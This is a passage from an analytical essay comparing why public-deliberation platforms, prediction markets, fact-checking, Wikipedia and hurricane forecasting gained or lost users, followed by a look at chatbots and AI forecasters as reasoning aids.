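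The common claim that 200,000 people took part in vTaiwan is doubtful too. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* gives 200,000 as the size of the project's mailing list by 2020. The Uber case, the most famous, had about 2,000 voters.

### Why vTaiwan shrank

Ministries could ignore vTaiwan's results or, as the Bertelsmann Stiftung notes, refuse to discuss an issue there at all. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped start the project, called it "a tiger without teeth". In 2018, Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, said vTaiwan was not a high priority for the government and had come "close to death" at times.

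The new government used vTaiwan only for digital issues such as Uber, because people who cared about them were likely to be comfortable with an online platform. Chia-liang Kao, a co-founder of g0v, thought the government should have tried using it for pensions and labour law, which mattered to far more people. He also warned that if the government kept ignoring recommendations, people might see the consultations as a pretence of openness.

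Volunteers did much of the work, including running the meetings and the software, while ministries decided whether to act on the results. This resembles the mismatch Grudin described in office software, except that the volunteers had chosen the work and could stop. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, vTaiwan lost members after 2019 and the government turned to other ways of consulting the public. The pandemic then interrupted face-to-face meetings.

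The volunteers knew how others saw the decline. In March 2024, one of them found a passage about vTaiwan in a draft of the *Plurality* book and asked the others on g0v's chat server whether they should help revise it (g0v, 2024). The draft attributed a "relative decline" to the effort required, the government's freedom not to respond and the narrow range of topics. The published chapter mentions the pandemic first and describes the draft's three causes as challenges. The pandemic made things harder, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Yu's remark came two years before it.

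Tang gives a more political explanation in an interview published by archive.tw (2025). In 2014 the president's approval rating was 9%, so officials had little reason to resist a process that the public might trust more. In 2020 the government was popular, and civic programmers mostly helped carry out its pandemic policy instead of debating what the policy should be. Tang thinks public deliberation adds little unless an issue is urgent or officials don't know how to handle it.

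If Tang is right, demand for vTaiwan depended less on the quality of Polis than on how badly the government needed help. The timing only partly supports this explanation. Tang says that approval of the next government soon fell to around 30%, yet vTaiwan remained a low priority. Officials stayed interested in consultation but increasingly ran it themselves. Each ministry appointed participation officers to deal with the public, and for three years before the pandemic these officers discussed two cases a month.

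Money and personal sponsorship also mattered. Tang joined the cabinet in 2016 as a minister without a department and had no budget, even for travel. Tang says projects run from such a post often fade when the next minister arrives. Projects with a multi-year infrastructure budget are more durable because parliament has approved the budget and the next minister has to carry it out.

By 2025, vTaiwan had no direct government support. Its five to seven active contributors were holding events for about 50 people at a time. In December 2024, vTaiwan and the organisation that manages Taiwan's internet addresses ran a consultation on regulating AI, which attracted 104 online voters and 44 workshop participants. The volunteers say the National Human Rights Commission included some of this feedback in its recommendations on a draft AI law, but they have no figures on how many policies they have influenced.

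Chatbots now summarise opinions, which saves time, but the summaries need checking. In a discussion of fraud, participants used a Chinese word that can mean either an ordinary driver or someone who collects cash for criminals. An AI tool replaced it with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused participants.

Polis has remained in use elsewhere since vTaiwan's best years, so vTaiwan's decline doesn't show that people had stopped wanting to use the software. Gelauff's August 2026 survey lists a national deployment in Finland and a version for Britain's Department for Education. The largest conversation in his data, for a left-wing German movement in 2018, had 33,547 participants.

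### Does a duty to reply keep people involved?

Taiwan's government also runs Join, a petition and consultation site that sometimes uses Polis. If a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, the relevant agency must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects the proposal. In 2018 this requirement applied only to agencies that had agreed to take part.

Join has been far more popular than vTaiwan. Nearly five million people had joined it by 2018, and *Plurality* puts its lifetime users at roughly half the population, with an average of 11,000 visitors a day, or about one in a thousand of those users. Many people probably come for a single petition, but the site can work without frequent return visits. Tang said in 2025 that some recent petitions had drawn hundreds of thousands of signatures, compared with thousands in earlier years.

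Discussions on Join can also move beyond the original demand. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane people convicted of drunk driving, sexual assault or child abuse. They began in three camps, one of which thought caning was too lenient. The points they eventually agreed on were about prevention, and the proposals under consideration in 2018 included alcohol locks for cars.

Join has advantages besides the duty to reply that could explain its success. Civil servants run it, it covers topics from hospitals to school starting times, and signing a petition takes much less effort than following a vTaiwan consultation. An agency can meet its duty to reply by explaining why it is rejecting a petition. Such a reply may show people that somebody read the petition, but it doesn't give them any power over the decision.

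The best evidence that the rule matters to organisers comes from vTaiwan's own volunteers. They were worried that a 2024 anti-fraud law gave the government too much power, so they held a discussion about it. They could have just published their conclusions, but they submitted a proposal through Join, which offered a way to get an official answer. The proposal passed the signature threshold, and a follow-up meeting was due in October 2025.

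Two European platforms suggest that official support and a committed membership help in different ways. The German Pirate Party adopted LiquidFeedback in 2010. Members could vote on proposals or delegate their vote to someone else, who could delegate it again. A few members cast most of the votes, partly because others had delegated to them. The party was the natural audience for the results, but it treated them as advice and never decided how much weight to give them.

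Barcelona's city council launched Decidim in 2016. Residents can use it to propose ideas, comment on plans and help to allocate budgets. The council pays for the platform and uses it for its own planning. Unlike vTaiwan, Decidim therefore doesn't depend on volunteers to find a willing official, though it still needs the council's continued support.

None of these cases isolates the effect of a duty to reply. vTaiwan attracted participants in 2015 without such a duty, but a minister had asked for the platform and officials came to the meetings. This suggests people will take part if they have another reason to think a decision-maker is listening. A formal duty is probably more useful once the interested minister has left.

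Researchers could test this more directly with Join's records by comparing how often people returned after signing petitions that ended just above 5,000 signatures with how often they returned after signing ones that fell just short. The groups wouldn't be perfectly comparable, because determined organisers work hard to find the last few signatures. But if people in the first group returned more often even when an agency had rejected the petition, getting an answer would seem to matter to them whether or not they got their way.

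## What the seven histories have in common and where they differ

vTaiwan still had volunteers and participants after most ministries had lost interest in it. Most of the other tools had similar trouble. They found contributors more easily than they found anyone who would act on the results.

| Case | Contributors | Readers | Decision-makers | Payers | What ended or sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
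| Company prediction markets | Many at Google, too few in most firms | Staff who saw the prices | Seldom acted, though Ford did | The company | Google's first market faded when its founders left, but its second still runs |
| Classified intelligence market | 4,300 staff | Very few report writers | Almost none | A research agency | No office took it over, and the money ran out |
| Public forecasting platforms | Many for contests, few regulars | Visitors, researchers, some clients | A few, such as Czech ministries | Mostly philanthropists | Grants sustain Metaculus, but RAND's platform closed |
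| Public betting markets | Many, mainly for sport | News audiences | Hardly any known examples | Traders | Gamblers' demand, once the federal government stopped obstructing it |
| Argument maps | Students, few others | Teachers, few others | Teachers who give marks | Schools, grant-makers | Classroom use |
| Fact-checks and Community Notes | Journalists, volunteers | Few for articles, very many for notes | People about to share a post | Online platforms, grant-makers | Support from platforms, which Meta withdrew from its American fact-checkers |
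| vTaiwan | Thousands at its peak, later about 50 at an event | Participants, officials | Ministries, for a few years | Mostly volunteers, with their time | Ministries lost interest |

Argument mapping is the main exception, because outside schools it has struggled to find contributors too.

In most cases, the people who paid were not the main users, so a tool could lose its support while people were still using it. This happened to the classified market and to Meta's American fact-checking programme. Betting markets are safer in this respect because the traders pay.

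### Testing the explanations

Each of the eight common explanations for weak demand fits at least one case, but a good general explanation also has to account for the cases that seem to contradict it.

| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The information changes no decision | Gleangen, where executives wanted different questions | Betting markets grew enormously with few known effects on decisions |
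| It costs more than it is worth | The Diablo Canyon map, unfinished after 8,000 hours | Analysts could read the classified market's forecasts at no charge and still didn't cite them |
| It threatens someone's position | Four companies restricted or closed markets that forecast problems | A manager at Koch started a market that ran for nearly five years |
| People prefer confirmation | Very liberal readers were less keen on a fact-checked newsletter | Hewlett-Packard's market forecast printer sales, hardly a partisan subject, and still ended |
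| The format is laborious | Early argument mapping software | Fact-checks are easy to read, but few people who believe a false story see the one they need |
| Too few other people are there | Kialo's public site, according to one former user | Gleangen had more than 10,000 contributors but little visible influence |
| Nobody pays | vTaiwan relied on volunteers | Donors gave forecasting nearly $100 million, with few public successes |
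| The law forbids it | American betting markets before the boom | Looser rules brought in far more sports betting than useful forecasts |

Betting markets show that a tool can be popular without informing any decisions. The value of information is therefore a better explanation of why a manager ignores a forecast than of why a tool has few users. The Czech trial showed that choosing relevant questions doesn't guarantee influence either.

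Money and legal permission look more like preconditions. Without them a tool may shut down or never launch, but having them doesn't bring it readers or decision-makers who will use it.

Poor accuracy isn't on the list, and it would be a weak general explanation. Report writers ignored the classified market, although it was probably more accurate than their reports. Ford acted on its least accurate market, and betting grew without good evidence that the prices were better than free forecasts. Accuracy matters most when somebody is ready to act on a number, because a wrong one can do harm. A tool's reputation can also differ from its record, and many of the American officials doubted or didn't know the record of crowd forecasts.

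Poor usability is almost as weak an explanation, since the classified market had plenty of traders but still lacked people who would use its forecasts. Usability matters more when contributors have to do unfamiliar work, as they do with argument maps. Simple trading may also have helped Gleangen attract about seven times as many people as Google's first market, though Google had grown a lot between the two.

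### What cities did with successful trials

American city governments provide a larger and more uniform set of cases. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. Each tested a letter, email or other message, such as a simpler letter to people with unpaid traffic fines. On average, the messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

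The cities had good reasons to use the results. Their own staff had helped design the messages and dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began, and the messages were cheap to send. Yet when the researchers followed up two to six years later, the cities had adopted messages from only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of the others. It mattered far more whether the city had been sending a version of the message before the trial. If it had, it adopted the new wording 67% of the time. If the trial had introduced the message, it kept it only 12% of the time. The published percentages imply these counts:

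| | Significant benefit | No significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent a version of the message | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 adopted |
| Trial introduced the message | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted |

Good evidence seems to have mattered when a city had a routine it could fit into, though 21 trials are too few to be sure. Without one, good evidence hardly helped, and cities dropped even two new messages that had raised response rates by more than 20 percentage points.

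DellaVigna and colleagues mainly blame organisational inertia. An office that already sends a yearly reminder can easily change the wording. When a trial introduces a new reminder, somebody has to decide to keep sending it, and the cities that didn't keep the new messages sent nothing. Postage costs don't explain the gap in adoption between the two kinds of trial, because the gap was almost the same for online messages. It also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. Researchers and practitioners had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, a fifth of the actual one.

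The researchers also asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful message. Officials gave the highest rating to having senior decision-makers make it a priority, and the lowest to stronger evidence and reminders. One explained that if evaluation is not part of what a manager expects, "it falls off their priority list".

This fits several of the histories. Czech officials made better use of forecasts that fed into analysis already under way, and Community Notes appear in a feed that people are already reading. The classified market's forecasts had no regular place in intelligence reports. Google's first market is a partial counterexample, because it faded even though it forecast quarterly goals that the company set anyway and its prices appeared on the intranet home page. Putting a forecast where people will see it may not be enough if nobody has to respond to it.

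The result may not carry over fully to forecasting, because nobody decided at random which trials would use an existing message, and a reminder about a fine threatens few careers. An intelligence agency could run a closer test by putting crowd forecasts into a random half of its regular briefings and leaving the other forecasts on a separate website. It could then compare how often officials discussed or acted on the forecasts in each group.

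### Benefits that nobody sees

Some useful things spread slowly even among people who have no office routine to change. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Everett Rogers (2002) describes one such group, preventive innovations, which usually require action now to avoid an unwanted condition later. He attributes their slow spread partly to the delayed reward. Flood insurance and burglar alarms are familiar examples. A household pays for an alarm at once, and the benefit, if it works, is that a burglary doesn't happen.

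Forecasts of bad events have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 projects a 40% chance of failing, and managers then spend money that cuts the chance to 10%. About 90 projects succeed, but about 60 of them would have succeeded anyway. The warnings saved about 30, and nobody can tell which ones. The forecaster may even look badly calibrated, because only about 10% of the projects failed instead of the forecast 40%.

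Fact-checks fit this idea too, since their benefit is often a false belief that someone never forms or a post that they never share. Other tools fit it less well. vTaiwan's best results were new rules that anyone could read, and a good argument map should help its maker immediately. The idea also can't explain why some warnings, such as hurricane forecasts, find a large audience.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia depends on volunteers, as many of these tools do, but it has found many readers. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* puts its traffic over the past decade at about 508 million page views a day. More than 600,000 people with accounts edit it in a given month, which works out to roughly 850 daily page views per active editor.

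Readers don't have to contribute anything, join a group or learn a new format. They don't need to persuade a manager to act either, because the person who looks something up is usually the person who wants to know. An article can also stay useful for years, while a forecast loses most of its value once the event happens. Donations from the public help pay for the site.

Grudin's mismatch between work and benefit is very large on Wikipedia, where a small minority writes for everyone else. The mismatch does little harm because the editors volunteer. An office calendar works only if nearly every employee keeps it up to date, but an encyclopedia can be written by the few people who enjoy the work.

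Being free to read can't fully explain Wikipedia's success, because other free encyclopedias failed. Hill (2013), in *Almost Wikipedia*, compared Wikipedia with seven earlier attempts at a collaborative English-language online encyclopedia, using interviews and about 3,000 pages of archives. Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011) reports several of the differences Hill found. Wikipedia offered a familiar product, while some earlier founders wanted to reinvent the reference book. Wikipedia also used existing software, which left its founders free to recruit writers. One rival's founder had assumed that content "was the community's job", but said that "there was no community".

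Contributors to Wikipedia could also correct a sentence and never return. Hill found that people collaborated more when articles had no obvious owner, perhaps because they felt less pressure to write something impressive. But Koch and Cosmic Bazaar ranked people publicly and also attracted contributors. The best reward may depend on whether the task is a contest or a shared document.

Wikipedia may now be losing readers. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It blamed generative AI and AI search summaries.

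### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center is only loosely an example of collective reasoning, because it combines the output of computer models more than people's opinions. But its specialists had to decide, much as the intelligence analysts did, whether to use an outside source that might be more accurate than they were.

The Center took up AI models quickly, and began using them in its operations in late June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that its specialists consult. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead.

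The Center could fit the model into its existing routine. Its specialists issue a forecast for each storm every six hours and have long blended several models to produce it. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the Center tested the AI models before using them in operational decisions and has decades of experience adding new tools. People on the coast had nothing new to learn, because they still received an official forecast, with a warning about 36 hours before dangerous winds were due.

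The Center also scores itself in public. After each season it measures how far its forecasts were from the storms' actual paths, then compares them with a simple baseline that knows only how past storms behaved and how the current one is moving. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the formula:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

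If the baseline misses by 200 nautical miles and the official forecast misses by 60, the skill is 70%. In the Atlantic in 2025, the Center's skill at predicting storm paths two days ahead was 72%. Its average error was 53.4 nautical miles, which narrowly missed the year's target of 52 under a federal performance law. The Center also reported that DeepMind's model had slightly outperformed the Center's own forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead.

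Hurricane specialists' errors were already public, which may have made the AI model less threatening to them. A better model could reduce those errors, whereas a crowd forecast could expose the errors of an intelligence analyst whose accuracy nobody had measured. The specialists also kept control of the final forecast.

They had a good reason to keep it besides protecting their jobs. A model's predicted path can jump from one run to the next, while officials planning an evacuation need a steady forecast. So the Center, though it measures accuracy carefully, accepts slightly larger errors to keep its forecasts consistent. During Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smaller average error, but a former branch chief at the Center thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

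Preparing for a hurricane doesn't stop it from coming, so everyone can see whether it arrived and what it did to places that weren't ready. This helps explain the demand for hurricane forecasts, even though Rogers's theory might seem to predict little demand because evacuating is a preventive action. The Czech refugee forecast had the same advantage, since the refugees came whether or not ministries had planned for them. A warning that leads diplomats to prevent a war is much harder to credit, because the war never happens.

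### Why so few cases can't prove a cause

The Hurricane Center had an established routine, public scores, government money, legal targets and a visible danger. Any of these could have mattered most, and comparing the center with the classified market can't show which one did. The seven tools are also not a random sample, and they differ in age, country and purpose.

Hill's study has a similar weakness, because only one of the eight encyclopedias became a worldwide success. Suppose each project has a one-in-eight chance of having some irrelevant feature. The probability that Wikipedia has it and the other seven don't is

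1/8 × (7/8)⁷ ≈ 0.05.

Someone who checked 20 unrelated features of this kind should expect about one to separate Wikipedia perfectly from its rivals by chance. With only seven tools and two comparisons, a meaningless pattern is just as easy to find. The counterexamples are more reliable, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a supposed requirement is not always necessary, or not always sufficient.

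## General chatbots as everyday reasoning aids

Chatbots such as ChatGPT have found the large audience that most of the seven tools lacked, though nobody built them mainly to help groups reason. As with Wikipedia, the person who asks is usually the one who wants the answer, so nobody has to recruit forecasters or persuade a ministry first.

### What people ask ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) describes messages sent from personal ChatGPT accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. An AI model sorts a million messages from each month by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical guidance was the largest topic in September 2026, at 28.1% of messages. This topic includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about another fifth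 of messages sought information, so nearly half asked for guidance or information.

Most of these questions would never have gone to a prediction market or a fact-checker. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* gives a better idea of how many concern public affairs. It covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 that 65,689 American adults agreed to share. About 7.8% involved politics, government or law, and 43% of those were about society at large rather than the person's own taxes, benefits or legal situation. That is 3.4% of all conversations, or an average of fewer than two per person over the year.

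Only a small share of ChatGPT conversations are about public affairs, but their number may still be large. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by September 2025. If they all behaved like the Rutgers volunteers, they would have about 1.2 billion conversations a year about public affairs. This is a rough guess, because the volunteers were all American and may have been unusually keen users.

ChatGPT also reaches people while they are making decisions, which few older tools managed. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions was the largest category of American work requests, at 21.6%. Requests related to giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. These figures exclude company accounts and can't show whether the answers changed any decisions.

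### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On X, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok in a reply and ask "is this true?" Grok answers in the same public thread, so researchers can study the exchanges. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) searched for four phrases and collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. This was a 10% sample, so people probably made about 480,000 requests in those two months with those phrases alone.

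Grok is far quicker than Community Notes and covers many more posts. Its median reply came 59 seconds after the request. Only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about ever displayed a note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok.

Grok also tells users when it judges a post to be true, which the older systems rarely do. Of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. In a database covering 39 professional fact-checking organisations, only 8% of verdicts confirmed a claim as true. Community Notes never displays notes saying that a post is accurate, however highly people rate those notes, though volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the questioned posts.

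Grok's accuracy is harder to establish. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues, who counted about 1.56 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. They hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (57.9% and 59.3% of the time), and with so few posts the difference is too small to mean much. But because the fact-checkers agreed with each other so little, their ratings are an unreliable standard for measuring accuracy. The study also tested Grok-3, which is now an old version.

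Perplexity's model agreed with 84% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts from 2026 and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though two AI systems can make the same mistake. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so readers often had little to check.

Renault and colleagues also found that people asking Grok leaned Republican, while those asking Perplexity leaned Democratic. If that pattern lasts, Republicans and Democrats could get their verdicts from different systems.

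Few people besides the asker see Grok's answers on X. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 requests of all kinds from the first 12 weeks after X built Grok into its threads in March 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes. In the sample, 76.8% of users asked only once, but this probably overstates how many people tried Grok and gave up, because the replies were sampled at random and someone who asked five times might appear only once.

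### One tariff, three tools

Suppose a furniture importer is about to order $200,000 of chairs, and a new tariff adds $40,000 to the cost. A court may strike the tariff down within three months. Waiting to find out would cost the importer $16,000 in lost sales. If the government won't refund tariffs that importers have already paid, waiting makes sense when the chance of the court striking the tariff down is above 40% ($16,000 / $40,000).

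The importer could look for a prediction market. In Asterisk, Dan Schwarz counts 196 markets on tariff policy, with $144 million of trading, and considers them the most valuable of the policy markets he studied. If one of them fits, the importer can read the price in a few seconds. Reading the resolution criteria takes longer but matters, because a ruling that the government appeals might not count. If no market fits, the importer can't easily start one, since Schwarz says only the play-money site Manifold lets users create their own. Suppose a suitable market exists and its price implies a 60% chance.

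An argument map would show why lawyers disagree. Under "The court will strike down the tariff", one item might be the reason that the law never mentions tariffs, and another might be the objection that judges usually defer to the president on trade. A map with 12 items would take 46 decisions, by the count used for the resident's letter to the council, and 16 hours, at the Society Library's rate of 80 minutes per item. The importer would need a map that somebody else had already made, and it still wouldn't give the probability that the court will strike down the tariff.

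With a chatbot, the importer can describe the order in a sentence or two and ask whether to wait. A good answer would explain the case, give a rough probability, and point out that refunds matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that importers who have already paid will get their money back if the tariff falls. Waiting then saves an average of

0.6 × 0.5 × $40,000 = $12,000,

which is less than the $16,000 it costs. The importer should order now, even though the market's 60% seemed to favour waiting.

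| | Prediction market | Argument map | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the importer does | Finds a contract and reads its rules | Finds a map or makes one | Describes the order and asks |
| Time | Minutes, if a contract exists | Minutes to read, about 16 hours to make | Seconds, or longer for a research report |
| What comes back | A probability | Reasons on each side | Prose about this order, perhaps with a probability |
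| Follow-up questions | Only if another contract covers them | Somebody has to add to the map | Answered at once |
| Who else sees the result | Everyone | Anyone with access to the map | Usually nobody |
| Can others score it later? | Yes | No | Rarely |

The chatbot spares the importer most of the work that put people off the older tools. The importer doesn't have to assemble a crowd or learn a format. The question can also be vague, which would have been useful to the officials who, according to the Swift Centre's director, needed help deciding what to ask. An expert in trade law could give the same help, but would charge for it and might not be available that afternoon.

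Someone who uses a chatbot's answer still has to notice when it is wrong, which is hard if they don't know the subject. Before the 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

### Choosing the less accurate answer

Schwarz invites readers to pick a topic they care about, look for it on Polymarket, and then ask Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. He bets that "you'll prefer Claude's take, even if it is less accurate". People want the history and an explanation along with the probability, and they want to ask what to do next, but a market can't help them plan. In his view, the main problem for forecasting is now getting good information to people rather than producing it.

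Preferring the less accurate source can be sensible. Suppose the chatbot's estimate of the chance that the tariff will fall is 30%, and the market's estimate of 60% is correct. If there is a 50% chance of refunds, the importer should order now under either estimate, so the chatbot's error costs nothing. If refunds are impossible, the importer should wait, and trusting the chatbot costs an average of $8,000 (0.6 × $40,000 − $16,000). The chatbot is more useful when the importer has overlooked something important, while the market is more useful when the decision depends on the probability itself.

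Nobody seems to have tested Schwarz's bet, and he has a stake in it because his company sells AI forecasting. Researchers could give people who face real decisions a market price, a chatbot's answer, or both, then record which they preferred and how well they chose. Asking only about preference would miss the cases where a pleasant explanation leads people to choose badly.

In Collier's *Behind the scenes*, an interview about the essay, Schwarz expects people to get this kind of information from AI within five years, whatever happens to prediction markets. Chatbots and prediction markets can also work together, because a chatbot that searches the web can find the market price and explain it. Losing readers would hurt a platform like Metaculus more than a betting market, because Metaculus's funders presumably want people to read its forecasts.

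### What private answers leave out

Prediction markets record dated prices that anyone can compare with what happened. A chatbot may tell an importer only that a tariff "could well be struck down", and nobody else will see the answer. Researchers can score a chatbot on a standard set of questions, but the score won't show whether it gave thousands of importers bad advice about one tariff.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that AI systems should make claims that people could prove wrong, and state the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold. In the tariff case, the chatbot might add that its advice depends on the court ruling within three months. That would help the importer notice when to reconsider, but it wouldn't create a public record.

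People who ask a chatbot the same question may also get different answers. ChatGPT's answer about the election "depends on who's asking", according to the title of CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). The post describes an experiment in which 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions about the midterms from their own accounts. Each person asked twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off, which helps to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers.

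A market price gives people who disagree a common starting point. Schwarz thinks this could be the markets' most valuable remaining use. He argues that most decisions follow norms and social consensus, so a number everyone has seen in the news may influence an organisation more than advice one employee got in private. An employee who cites a market price of 60% to the boss can also expect the boss to find the same figure.

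Chatbots also miss much of what people know but haven't written down. A chatbot with access only to Siemens's planning tools would probably have missed the software delay that the company's internal market predicted.

Chatbot users reveal private information, sometimes a lot of it. But what one importer says about suppliers or lawyers doesn't normally reach the next importer who asks. OpenAI may train later models on conversations unless users opt out, but this is a slow and unreliable way to pass on news about a court case.

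### Do a billion conversations amount to collective reasoning?

The best argument for general chatbots as reasoning aids is that they draw on what many people have already written. A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, including conflicting reports and arguments about the same events. Schwarz compares this to an expert forecaster who reads widely and combines the material into one judgement. On this view, a chatbot can use what it has learned to answer almost any question, while a betting market covers only what traders enjoy betting on.

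Chatbots could also help groups more directly. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, suggest that an AI system could challenge a team that agrees too easily or draw attention to a minority view. Bobek and colleagues propose using requests to Grok to show Community Notes volunteers which posts people doubt. In their data, though, posts with more requests to Grok were no more likely to get a helpful note.

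The argument against treating chatbots as collective reasoning tools is that they combine what many people have written before anyone asks a question, and users then do little to correct the result. A Rutgers University study found that only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answers. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of them and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. When people disputed an answer, 80% of the time they mostly asserted something they already believed. Some may have checked answers elsewhere without telling ChatGPT, but then nobody else learned from the check.

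Sharing an adviser can even make a group's combined judgement worse while making each member's better. Suppose n people estimate the chance that the tariff will fall. If each typically misses by s percentage points, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the average of their estimates typically misses by

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

Suppose 100 people each make an estimate that is typically off by 20 points, and their errors are uncorrelated. The average of their estimates will typically be off by 2 points. Now suppose they all consult the same chatbot. Their individual errors shrink to 15 points, but the correlation between them rises to 0.5 because people now tend to make the same mistakes. The average is then typically off by 10.7 points, more than five times as much as before, even though each person has become more accurate.

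These numbers are invented and exaggerate the change, because people who read the same news already shared some errors before chatbots existed. The loss also matters only where something combines people's judgements, such as a market, a poll or an election. But the direction of the effect is still a concern. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) says that feedback between people and AI systems is already making ideas more alike and could also split people into groups with different beliefs. Both could happen at once if chatbots adapt their political answers to each user while repeating the same factual mistakes to everyone.

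Feedback can also make weak evidence look strong. Marchal and colleagues describe an AI system that finds a made-up story on social media about a company's collapse and reports it as news. Other systems then repeat the report, so one rumour seems to have several independent sources.

On balance, the case against counting general chatbots as collective reasoning tools is stronger. A chatbot does combine many people's information, which is half of what such a tool does, but it mostly helps individuals one at a time. For example, an importer who asks a chatbot about a court case may make a better decision without helping other importers or the court. Chatbot companies could partly address this by publishing dated probabilities for the public questions users ask most often, so that everyone could see the same forecasts and score them later. People with unpublished information would still need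 a reason to share it.

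## AI systems built for forecasting, fact-checking and deliberation

An AI system built for forecasting has to give a probability, which people can score later, whereas a general chatbot can tell an importer only that a tariff "could well" fall. Other systems help groups write statements their members can accept, or help fact-checkers find claims worth checking. The evidence on performance is much better for forecasting systems than for the other two kinds.

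### AI forecasters against the best humans

An AI forecaster is usually one or more language models inside a program that manages the research. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out irrelevant or old results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

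Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten Pro Forecasters with a team of ten AI forecasters, or bots. It picks the bots by their results on separate questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. It also hides the Pros' answers from the bots. If an event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

If the Pros gave an event a 60% chance, the bots gave it 50%, and it happens, the bots score −18.2. If it doesn't happen, the formula uses each team's probability that it wouldn't.

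The last column below converts the average scores Wilson reported into the probability the bots would have assigned to an outcome that the Pros put at 60%.

| Contest | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
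| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The two teams were almost level in summer 2026. The published p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have been better. Individually, four of the ten human Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots is no substitute for choosing good ones.

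Results on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), are similar. FRI had earlier extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

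FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions for that comparison in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of AI systems that answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but FRI also accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Metaculus avoids the problem because its Pros and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

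Another objection is that AI systems could do well on ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms by copying the current market price, which they can see. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had beaten the price they were given. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better by a statistically convincing margin. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

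Dominus reasonably corrected for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 of 527 forecasters would appear to beat the market price by luck, even if none were better than it. The correction could also hide a small real advantage. But someone who can see a market price gains little from a system that only matches it. AI forecasters are more useful on the many questions that have no market.

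### Who uses AI forecasts

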